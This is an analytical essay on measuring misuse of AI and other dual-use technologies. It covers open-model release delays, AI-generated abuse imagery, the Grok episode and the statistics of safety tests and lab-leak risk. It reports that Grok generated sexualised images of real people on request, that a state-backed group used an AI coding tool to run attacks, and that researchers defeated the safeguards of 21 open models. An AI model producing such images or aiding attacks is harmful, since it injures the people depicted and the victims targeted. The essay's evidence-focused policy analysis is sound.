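Any limit is likely to be temporary because the cost of reproducing an AI capability keeps falling. Toner therefore distinguishes between tracking the most advanced models and keeping a particular skill, such as the ability to engineer smallpox, from terrorists. A government can do the first by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to do the second it has to watch more and more people as the cost falls. Toner compares the second task to policing a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land are enough to make its owner a suspect.

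The time a limit buys is the shorter of two periods: the time until another developer openly releases an equivalent model, and the time until the attacker can afford to build one. If building it costs C today, the attacker can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the second period is:

log(C / B) / log(f) years

Suppose the model costs $100 million, the cost falls by three quarters each year, and a criminal group can spend $1 million. The group would have to wait about 3.3 years. But if a rival releases a comparable model after five months, it would have to wait only that long.

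At present the first period is nearly always the shorter one, so one developer's restraint delays access by months, while a rule that covered every developer might delay it by years. An American rule would not do this, because the best open model is Chinese and is 84 days ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure. If the United States had forbidden all American open releases, the most capable model available for download would be the same.

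China's draft export controls would not do this either, because they are least strict on open releases. The House Homeland Security Committee, however, mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, the delay from other limits could be considerably longer.

According to the committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. If this copying explains much of the developers' progress, American companies could also lengthen the lag by protecting their hosted models better. The committee doesn't say by how many months, and it has a political interest in attributing Chinese success to theft.

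### American companies and Chinese models

The same investigation shows what American companies would lose under a limit. The committee's chairmen found that these companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, have paid the developers nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses the models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one could take six months.

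Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the chairmen's fear that these models will become as hard to remove as the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress later paid to replace. The comparison is only partly right, because a company keeps a model it has downloaded even if the developer goes out of business or Beijing forbids further exports. IANS also notes that running the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Hidden faults in the model and the licence terms on later versions are more serious worries. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

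Restricting American companies' use of these models might make the companies less dependent on China, but it would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would not follow the rule. By Anderljung and Hazell's measure, the restriction would be very badly targeted. A limit on American open models could work against the chairmen's aims, since companies that want a model of their own would have fewer alternatives to the Chinese ones. The first group of recommendations in the chairmen's report is about building an American alternative.

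The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. In five months, software companies can fix many of the flaws that a new model finds, especially if they get access to it first, but that is far too little time to replace the old computer systems in a power grid or develop the broad vaccines that Toner recommends. Toner argues that better forecasts also help, because defenders can start before a dangerous ability appears. Toner thinks this preparation should already be under way for models that help novices create known pathogens. Filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking, which matters a good deal because a filter that kept knowledge of dangerous virology out of the next few generations of open models would give vaccine developers much more than five months, provided that nearly every model developer used it.

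## How often are AI models misused?

The value of a delay or a filter depends on how many people would otherwise misuse the model, and how badly. Nobody has an overall figure. The best counts are of sexual images, which people often post in public. The evidence on hacking and fraud is mostly descriptions of individual cases, and there is almost nothing to count for biological and chemical weapons.

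### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. A news item on the page of IWF's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026) adds that more AI-made images appeared in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

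The charity has also published two much larger growth rates for 2025. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts the reports that contained such material, which rose from 193 to 491. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) counts videos, which rose by 26,362%, from 13 to 3,440. All three rates can be right because they measure different things. Together they imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, though this may only reflect where the analysts looked. The shift to video is bad news in any case, because 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026).

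The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. The 491 reports with AI-made material were about one in 635 of these. This is AI's share of the abuse material the charity knows about, not the share of AI use that is abusive, which we could only calculate if we knew the total number of images people make with AI.

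The counts also leave out anything that stays on a private computer or in an encrypted chat. If an AI image is realistic enough to pass for a photograph, analysts may record it as abuse material made without AI. The totals don't include which models the offenders used, so they can't show whether more of the material comes from open or closed models.

### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the tools for making deepfakes rather than the images themselves. On Civitai, a site where people share image models, it found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. A variant is an open model that somebody has trained further, in this case to depict a particular person. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Of about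 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women. One of the people labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Some of these variants may be for parody or other harmless purposes. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual images of real people, so uploaders have a reason to leave those tags off. The main gap is that nobody can see what people made after downloading, and one download may lead to thousands of images or to none.

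It also matters whether one counts variants or downloads. Hawkins and colleagues examined variants of Flux, a popular open image model, on Civitai and a larger sharing site, Hugging Face. They excluded variants with very few downloads.

| Site | Share of Flux variants that depict real people | Share of Flux downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% |
| Civitai | 35% | 21% |

On Civitai, this was a common use of Flux on either measure.

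In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised by their makers for harmful purposes, and found 23,947. These were 83% of the 28,948 image models their searches returned, but they used search terms such as "nudify", so the percentage doesn't measure how common such models are among image models in general. Their definition of harmful was also broad, covering anything that a major site's policy prohibited or restricted, including ordinary pornography and copyright infringement. Of the 23,947 models, 935 (4%) offered likenesses of real people and 1,105 (5%) offered sexual depictions of minors.

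The study is more useful as evidence of what happens when one site tightens its rules. Civitai did so on April 23, 2025, and the next day a large batch of its harmful models appeared on CivArchive, a site with no published content policy. Civitai had almost as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451). Wang and colleagues found that 12% of all the harmful models were still available on CivArchive after their original site had banned them.

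### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owns the social network X. xAI ran Grok on its own computers, so the company kept all the controls that the developer of an open model gives up. From December 2025, X users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. This took one step, whereas someone who wanted a fake nude previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image and publish it somewhere else, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*.

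Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on December 31, after Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Several groups tried to estimate how many were sexual. The Times used AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000, and Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected another 20,000 that 8,500 users had requested. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period.

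| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% (1.8 million) |
| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% (about 3 million) |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which Grok met a request to sexualise a real person | 3.05% |

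Given their definitions, the first three estimates are reasonably consistent with each other and with a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 in the Times estimate and about 270,000 in the CCDH's. The three January percentages may include images that were not abusive, since some of the people shown may have asked Grok to alter their own photographs.

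The figures for children are less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children in its sample of 20,000, and scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the result as 23,000. Sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

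X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothing. The 3.05% figure covers a period after these restrictions. It can't be compared directly with the January figures, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user had explicitly asked for such an image of a real person. The rate had probably fallen a great deal, but Grok was still fulfilling these requests throughout the five weeks.

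Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. If all of these conversations had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8%. The researchers also had to infer consent from the wording. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the users said the picture was of themselves.

These estimates cover only what Grok posted in public. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. X has also made outside research difficult. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the company blocked AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, from studying such images.

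A company's control over its model therefore protects people only if the company uses that control. xAI could have restricted these edits before it launched the feature. But once it decided to act, it cut the number of images sharply within days, whereas the maker of Flux can't do anything about the variants people have already downloaded.

### The response in Britain and the EU

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. By October 14 it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence to decide whether to issue a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's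 *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

The British government also promised new laws. In January, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that the Crime and Policing Bill would ban "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked, and that powers to criminalise making intimate images without consent would come into force within weeks (NEN, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

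The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage the risks they create. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.

The ban seems justified because these tools have almost no legitimate use. However, it may miss a lot of abuse if regulators interpret "nudification" narrowly. Fontana and colleagues found that 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while 60% involved making clothes more revealing. Many users reached a sexual image through a series of small edits.

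Two studies that Fontana and colleagues cite also support Vergnolle's concern about enforcement. In the first, an earlier test, researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported copyright violations instead, X removed the images quickly. The second study, of three forums where people make fake intimate images, found that a new American law had not reduced activity there.

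### One set of cases, several misuse rates

The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed produce very different misuse rates, depending on what one divides by.

| Denominator | Misuse | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public conversations with Grok in the sample | 1,526 | 2,039,067 | 0.07% |
| Conversations in which Grok made an image | 1,526 | 50,041 | 3.05% |
| Users who asked for an image | 839 | About 20,000 | 4.2% |

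If a regulator accepts a misuse rate of up to 1%, Grok passes on the first line and fails on the other two. X's claim that more than 99.9% of conversations involved no such abuse and a campaigner's claim that about one in 24 people who asked for an image obtained an abusive one would both be true. The campaigner's figure is more relevant to a decision about the image tool, because most of the two million conversations did not involve making an image and so don't show whether the tool is safe.

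Counting victims could lead to yet another decision, because the number of victims can grow while the rate stays the same. At Grok's January posting pace, a rate of 3.05% would have meant about 134,000 abusive images in nine days. A regulator might reasonably accept 3% for a small service but not for X. The rate is also the same whether a hundred images show one woman or a hundred different women, although these are different harms.

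For an open model, the number of downloads is often the only total available. If the same 839 people had each downloaded a model and made the images privately, the public record would include the 839 downloads but none of the misuse.

The figures for users are the most helpful in choosing a remedy. Nine people were responsible for a fifth of the cases, and 170 repeat users were responsible for 56%. Closing the nine people's accounts might have prevented a fifth of the abuse with almost no effect on anyone else, unless they opened new ones.

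### Hacking and fraud

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it said that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

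OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mostly to work faster on ordinary tasks such as research and coding. By November it had found experimental malware that used Gemini to rewrite its own code. According to a Carrier Management headline (2026), Amazon said hackers had used AI to breach 600 firewalls in weeks.

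These reports show that criminals use AI for serious attacks. But readers can't calculate a misuse rate from them, because the companies don't say how many accounts or requests they examined to find the cases. The reports also leave out any cases the companies didn't detect or chose not to publish.

A rising count of abusive accounts is hard to interpret because it may reflect better detection. Suppose a company has 1,000 abusive accounts in one year and catches 10% of them. The next year it has 800 and catches 20%. It will report an increase from 100 to 160, although the number of abusive accounts fell by a fifth. A company with poor monitoring could report no misuse.

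A rate per user would also hide much of the harm. Anthropic's extortion case involved one criminal and at least 17 victims, so it would barely change the rate on a service with millions of customers. And the company can usually see only the part of a crime that involves its model. It may know that somebody asked for a convincing fake email from a bank, but not whether anyone lost money.

### Self-hosted models

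SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* is the best attempt so far to study open models in use. Researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, so the owners of these machines had changed a setting, perhaps by accident.

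The researchers could read the standing instructions for about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed. If every hidden set of instructions could also enable harmful activity, the figure would be 77%. The true figure is surely much closer to 1.9%, but the survey doesn't show exactly where it falls.

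By a stricter count, at least 201 computers, or 0.1%, had standard "uncensored" instructions that explicitly removed the model's safeguards. SentinelOne treats this as a minimum because the researchers could read only some of the instructions.

Neither figure measures actual misuse. A novelist may want an uncensored model to write a violent scene, and a fraudster can write scam emails using a model with ordinary instructions. Someone other than the owner may be responsible for the misuse, since strangers can send requests to an exposed computer. The number of computers is also a poor guide to activity, because 36% of them appeared only once and accounted for less than 1% of the researchers' observations.

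The survey's most serious limitation is that it leaves out every computer with Ollama's default settings. Under those settings, a model accepts requests only from its owner, so a scan of the internet cannot find it, and criminals have good reason to keep it that way.

### Biological and chemical weapons

No publicly confirmed attack appears to have involved an AI model helping someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the evidence is about capability, including OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and the drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins. However, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan other kinds of mass violence, despite safeguards.

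An empty record is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. Capable chatbots have been public for about four years. If AI-assisted attacks occurred at random at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in that time would be:

| Average rate of attacks | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| One every 2 years | 14% |
| One every 10 years | 67% |
| One every 50 years | 92% |

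So the record makes a rate of one attack every two years look unlikely, but we can hardly tell from it whether the rate is one every ten years or one every fifty. That difference is very important when an attack could kill thousands of people.

The table also overstates how much evidence the record provides, because it assumes the risk was the same in all four years. Models in 2023 had much less knowledge of biology than those in 2026, so most of the record is weak evidence about current models. If only the past year is relevant, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no attack even if attacks happened once every two years on average.

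The empty record is not strong evidence for restrictions either. Safeguards might have worked, but such attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed, so the record would probably look nearly the same if the safeguards had done nothing. Failed attempts might be more informative, though the police may keep them secret and AI companies may not recognise them.

### Comparing open and closed models fairly

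Most of the well-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, mainly because their use is easier to observe. A company that runs a model can search its own records, and Grok posted its images publicly, so anyone could count them. Nobody can do this for a model on a private machine. The published cases therefore don't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, or that open models are safe.

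Comparing test results for one kind of model with the misuse record of the other would also be unfair. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21 open models they tried. That shows people could do this, but it doesn't measure how many have.

There is enough evidence about sexual images for a rough comparison. The Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The "Celebrity" variants on Civitai were downloaded 14.9 million times in about two years. If one download in ten led to a single sexual image, the total would be about 1.5 million. If each downloader made dozens, it would be far larger than Grok's. Both assumptions are plausible, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

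Even accurate misuse rates would need careful interpretation, because people who want to misuse a model choose between closed and open models. When a closed service refuses them, some will switch to an open model, so the open model's misuse rate will be higher partly because the closed service's safeguards worked. The marginal risk of open release depends on how many of these people would have given up without an open model, which neither rate measures.

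## What evidence would settle the dispute

The right data would settle some of these disagreements. The table lists five questions that data could answer, each with a finding that should change minds on either side.

| Question | Should move supporters of permission | Should move supporters of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| How often do self-destruct fuzes fail in war? | Surveys of randomly chosen strikes find rates well above the limit | The surveys find rates below the limit, even on soft ground |
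| Do approved buyers keep to the declared use? | Surprise inspections of randomly chosen buyers find frequent misuse | Inspectors find very little, using methods known to catch misuse |
| Do misusers need open-weight models? | Many of those caught had tried other tools and failed | Nearly all had an equally good substitute |
| Does a restriction reduce total harm? | Harm falls where the rule applies and does not rise elsewhere | Misusers switch to other tools within weeks |
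| What do mines add in battle? | Units without mines hold ground just as well | Units with mines lose far fewer soldiers |

Both sides should agree on which findings would settle the dispute before anyone looks at the evidence, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. No survey can refute the claim that a safe way of using a capability exists, so anyone who defends the capability on that ground must also name a failure rate at which they would stop defending it. The question studied also has to match the objection. For example, a perfect record for self-destruct fuzes should not persuade a campaigner who objects mainly to the deaths during the attack.

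### What a clean test shows

Supporters of permission often rely on tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the solution to:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

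So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

GAO reported that the Pentagon tested nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines and none stayed live. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/67,000, or about 45 in a million. At that rate, about five of the 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War would have stayed live. But it would take 500,000 tests without a failure to establish the Pentagon's 2020 figure of 6 in a million, and 300,000 to establish its older claim that the battery backup works more than 99.999% of the time. The Pentagon may have multiplied separate failure rates for the timer and the battery, which is valid only if the two fail independently. Desert heat, for example, might damage both.

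The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the tests. More tests at the same proving ground would lower it further, but they would not show how the mines perform in mud or after 20 years in a depot. Pooling different types of mine causes a similar problem. If only 2,000 of the 67,000 mines had been of one type, the tests of that type would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.15%.

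### Verifying a 1% limit

King and colleagues calculated how many bomblets a government would have to fire to verify the 1% failure rate that some states wanted in the cluster munitions treaty.

| Duds found | Bomblets needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

To verify a dud rate below 1%, a test of 10,000 bomblets can include no more than 83 duds. The limit is below 100 because a type with a true dud rate of 1% will often do slightly better by luck. The British acceptance tests of the M85 found 22 duds out of 2,940, or about 0.75%. By this standard, they did not verify a rate below 1%, because a type with a true rate of 1% would do at least that well about one time in ten.

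The requirement should probably be stricter, because bomblets from the same shell do not fail independently. If the shell opens badly, many of them fail together. Let m be the number of bomblets in a shell and r the correlation between their failures. The test then needs more bomblets by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 49 bomblets and a correlation of only 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 3.4, so a clean test would need about 1,000 bomblets instead of 299.

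The tester should also fix the size of the test in advance. King and colleagues describe a procedure that extends a test after a dud to the next number in the table. This gives the manufacturer extra chances to pass. If the manufacturer can extend the test after the first and second duds, a type with a failure rate of 1% will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The strength of evidence about a safeguard depends on how often the safeguard had to work. In the Norwegian tests of the M85, the self-destruct mechanism had to work only 35 times and failed nine times, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Similarly, a million requests from ordinary use of an AI model are poor evidence about its safety filter if only 50 of them were harmful. Even a million harmful test requests would not give a reliable upper limit on misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests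 at random. They keep trying until one works, and then they can share it.

### Which past cases are similar enough?

Anyone who estimates a risk from past events must choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to count. A broad class contains more data but may include many cases unlike the one in question, while a narrower class may contain hardly any events. This choice was part of a dispute about laboratory-made flu viruses, in which two estimates of the same kind of risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

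Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and other researchers had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might let the virus spread between people. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for such experiments so that it could assess the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and based their estimate on past laboratory accidents:

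1. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections. Laboratories of all levels that handled the most dangerous agents had worked for 2,044 laboratory-years in total. This suggests at least a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year.
2. Various models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic.
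3. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the lower number seems to be a slip.
4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths gives an expected toll of about 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

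In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical averages ignored his laboratory's safeguards. He started from the same accident reports but counted only viral infections, of which there were none. He treated this as a rate below one per 70,000 person-years, then reduced it step by step. The table shows how far each step moves his estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

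| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, per person with access (ten people in his laboratory) | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, and experienced staff who work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

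Fouchier concluded that a worker infected in his laboratory would pass the infection on less than once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's most pessimistic inputs imply that one laboratory would cause a pandemic about once every 800 years.

The first dispute is over which reference class to use. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that nobody had shown that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories. They also pointed out that the upper limit after no infections in n laboratory-years is 3/n, not 1/n. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years included, that limit is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below their original 0.2%. The correct denominator would count only work on viruses at biosafety level 3, so the limit should be higher still.

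The other rows are about safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary and thought vaccination and drugs would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They also noted that many laboratories in the accident record already used vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had partly counted the same protection twice.

Fouchier also multiplied the factors as if the safeguards worked independently, although several depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If quarantine cuts the chance of spread from a noticed infection a hundredfold, but 10% of infections go unnoticed, it cuts the overall chance only about ninefold. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. That laboratory's safeguards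 could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material.

Fouchier was right that a laboratory with airtight cabinets is probably safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed extra safeguards among the reasons their estimate might be too high. He also pointed to a decade of such experiments without a recorded infection. But if six laboratories had each worked for all ten years, the 3/n rule would exclude only infection rates above 5% per laboratory-year, which is 25 times the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. That April, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) accepted that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also conceded that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

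He was replying to Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, who argued that the relevant risk was that of every laboratory doing this work. If each has a chance P of letting an infection escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is:

1 − (1 − P)^(n × y)

Klotz calculated a 45% chance for 30 laboratories over ten years at the historical rate, and a 0.03% chance at Fouchier's rate. Fouchier answered that just over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety practices. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories as of 2017.

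Klotz's choice seems right for a decision about funding, because a funding rule covers every laboratory that might apply for funding. Fouchier wanted the research to restart only in laboratories with safeguards comparable to his own, so his figure supports the claim that the research is safe in principle if demanding conditions are met.

A rough compromise is to take the historical infection rate, apply Fouchier's tenfold improvement to every laboratory, and assume that 10% of infections start a pandemic. This gives a one in 50,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or about one in 3,600 a year for 14 laboratories. That falls within the range of 0.002% to 0.1% a year that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated for the United States alone in a government-commissioned assessment, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. If a pandemic killed 17 million people,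 the compromise would imply nearly 5,000 expected deaths a year, so the risk would be serious even if Lipsitch and Inglesby had overstated it considerably.

Better data could narrow the range. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective the individual safeguards were. Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon had done the assessment, later called for basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017). Experiments could measure how often gloves tear or trained staff skip a step. Routine tests of laboratory workers would also find unnoticed infections.

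### Estimating what a restriction changes

Even an accurate misuse rate doesn't show how much harm a restriction would prevent. The simplest way to find out is to compare the harm before and after a restriction, but the main problem is that other things may have changed at the same time. Governments and companies also tend to act when harm is at its peak, so harm might have fallen anyway. For example, some of the drop in sexualised Grok images after X's restrictions may have come from a fad ending. Records from the months before a restriction help because they show whether harm was already falling.

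Another method is staged release, in which a supplier gives a capability to one group first and compares that group with people still waiting for it. The main confounder is selection, because suppliers usually begin with the customers they trust most, and a low misuse rate among them is poor evidence about the public. A supplier can avoid this by choosing the first group at random from everyone it is willing to serve.

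The groups have to be large if misuse is rare. Suppose 0.1% of users misuse a model and a new filter would halve that share. A company would need about 47,000 users with the filter and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company easily has enough users for this test, but a spyware company with a few dozen customers does not. Staged release also works badly for open-weight models, since anyone in the first group can pass a copy to the people who are waiting.

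Researchers can also compare places that have a rule with places that don't. Places that adopt a rule usually already differ from the others, as the members of the Mine Ban Treaty did. Comparing changes in misuse instead of levels of misuse removes differences that stay constant, but misuse may move from one place to the other.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 200 incidents | 140 incidents |
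| Country without it | 100 incidents | 110 incidents |

Comparing the two countries overstates the rule's effect if the rule moved incidents from one to the other. Incidents rose by 10% in the country without the rule. The same rise would have given the country with the rule 220 incidents, but it had 140, which suggests that the rule prevented 80. Now suppose that 20 of the 110 incidents in the country without the rule moved there because of it. Without them, incidents in that country would have fallen by 10%, and the expected figure for the country with the rule would be 180. It had 40 fewer than that, but 20 of those happened across the border, so the rule prevented 20 incidents, a quarter of the first estimate.

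### Collecting the missing data

Field audits would fill several of the gaps. An army could give auditors a list of its strikes and the number of bomblets fired in each, and clearance teams could search a random sample. The sample would include strikes that left no reported duds, which the Lebanese survey could not cover. Random checks would also improve export controls. To show that fewer than 1% of buyers break the rules, inspectors would need about 299 random visits without a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security made 54 pre-sale visits in 2025. Even if those visits had been random and found no violations, they would only have shown that the rate was below about 5%. Inspectors would also need a way to see how buyers use the product, because a clean visit means little if they could not have recognised misuse.

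Incident reports should be mandatory, because organisations have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that underreporting of laboratory infections is the rule internationally. A reporting law has to define an incident and state who must report it and to whom. It should also require organisations to report how often they use the capability, since a rate can't be calculated from the number of incidents alone. Reported incidents will probably rise in the first year of such a law even if actual harm doesn't, so that year is a poor baseline.

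Outside researchers can check whether a company is missing or hiding incidents, but they need access. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which researchers studying misuse must make. In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor" to protect researchers who do this in good faith and report flaws responsibly. This seems an easy reform, though companies would still need a way to tell genuine researchers from criminals who claim to be doing research.

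Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how much misuse nobody has found. Suppose a company finds 100 abusive accounts, outside auditors find 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The company found 40% of the accounts on the auditors' list, so if it is equally good at finding the others, the total is about:

100 × 50 / 20 = 250 accounts

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish and birds, estimates a total from the overlap between two separate searches. It would give a more accurate misuse rate than the companies' current reports. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because a skilled criminal who evades one search is more likely to evade the other.

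### Thresholds fixed in advance

New data will not end a dispute if each side can decide afterwards what the data mean. A government can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which findings will lead it to restrict a capability and which will lead it to relax a restriction. People who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on such a rule, because each side expects the results to support its view.

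A government outside the treaty could assess a new cluster shell by surveying strikes that had released 10,000 bomblets. It might promise to withdraw the shell if the survey found 120 or more duds, keep it if there were 83 or fewer, and continue the survey if the number fell in between. It would also have to define a dud and appoint someone independent to count them. Otherwise, the army could meet the threshold by not counting unarmed duds, as some manufacturers already do.

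This approach does not work for catastrophes, because even one is too many. The threshold has to be based on an earlier warning, such as a near miss in a laboratory or a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. These are less certain evidence, so some restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

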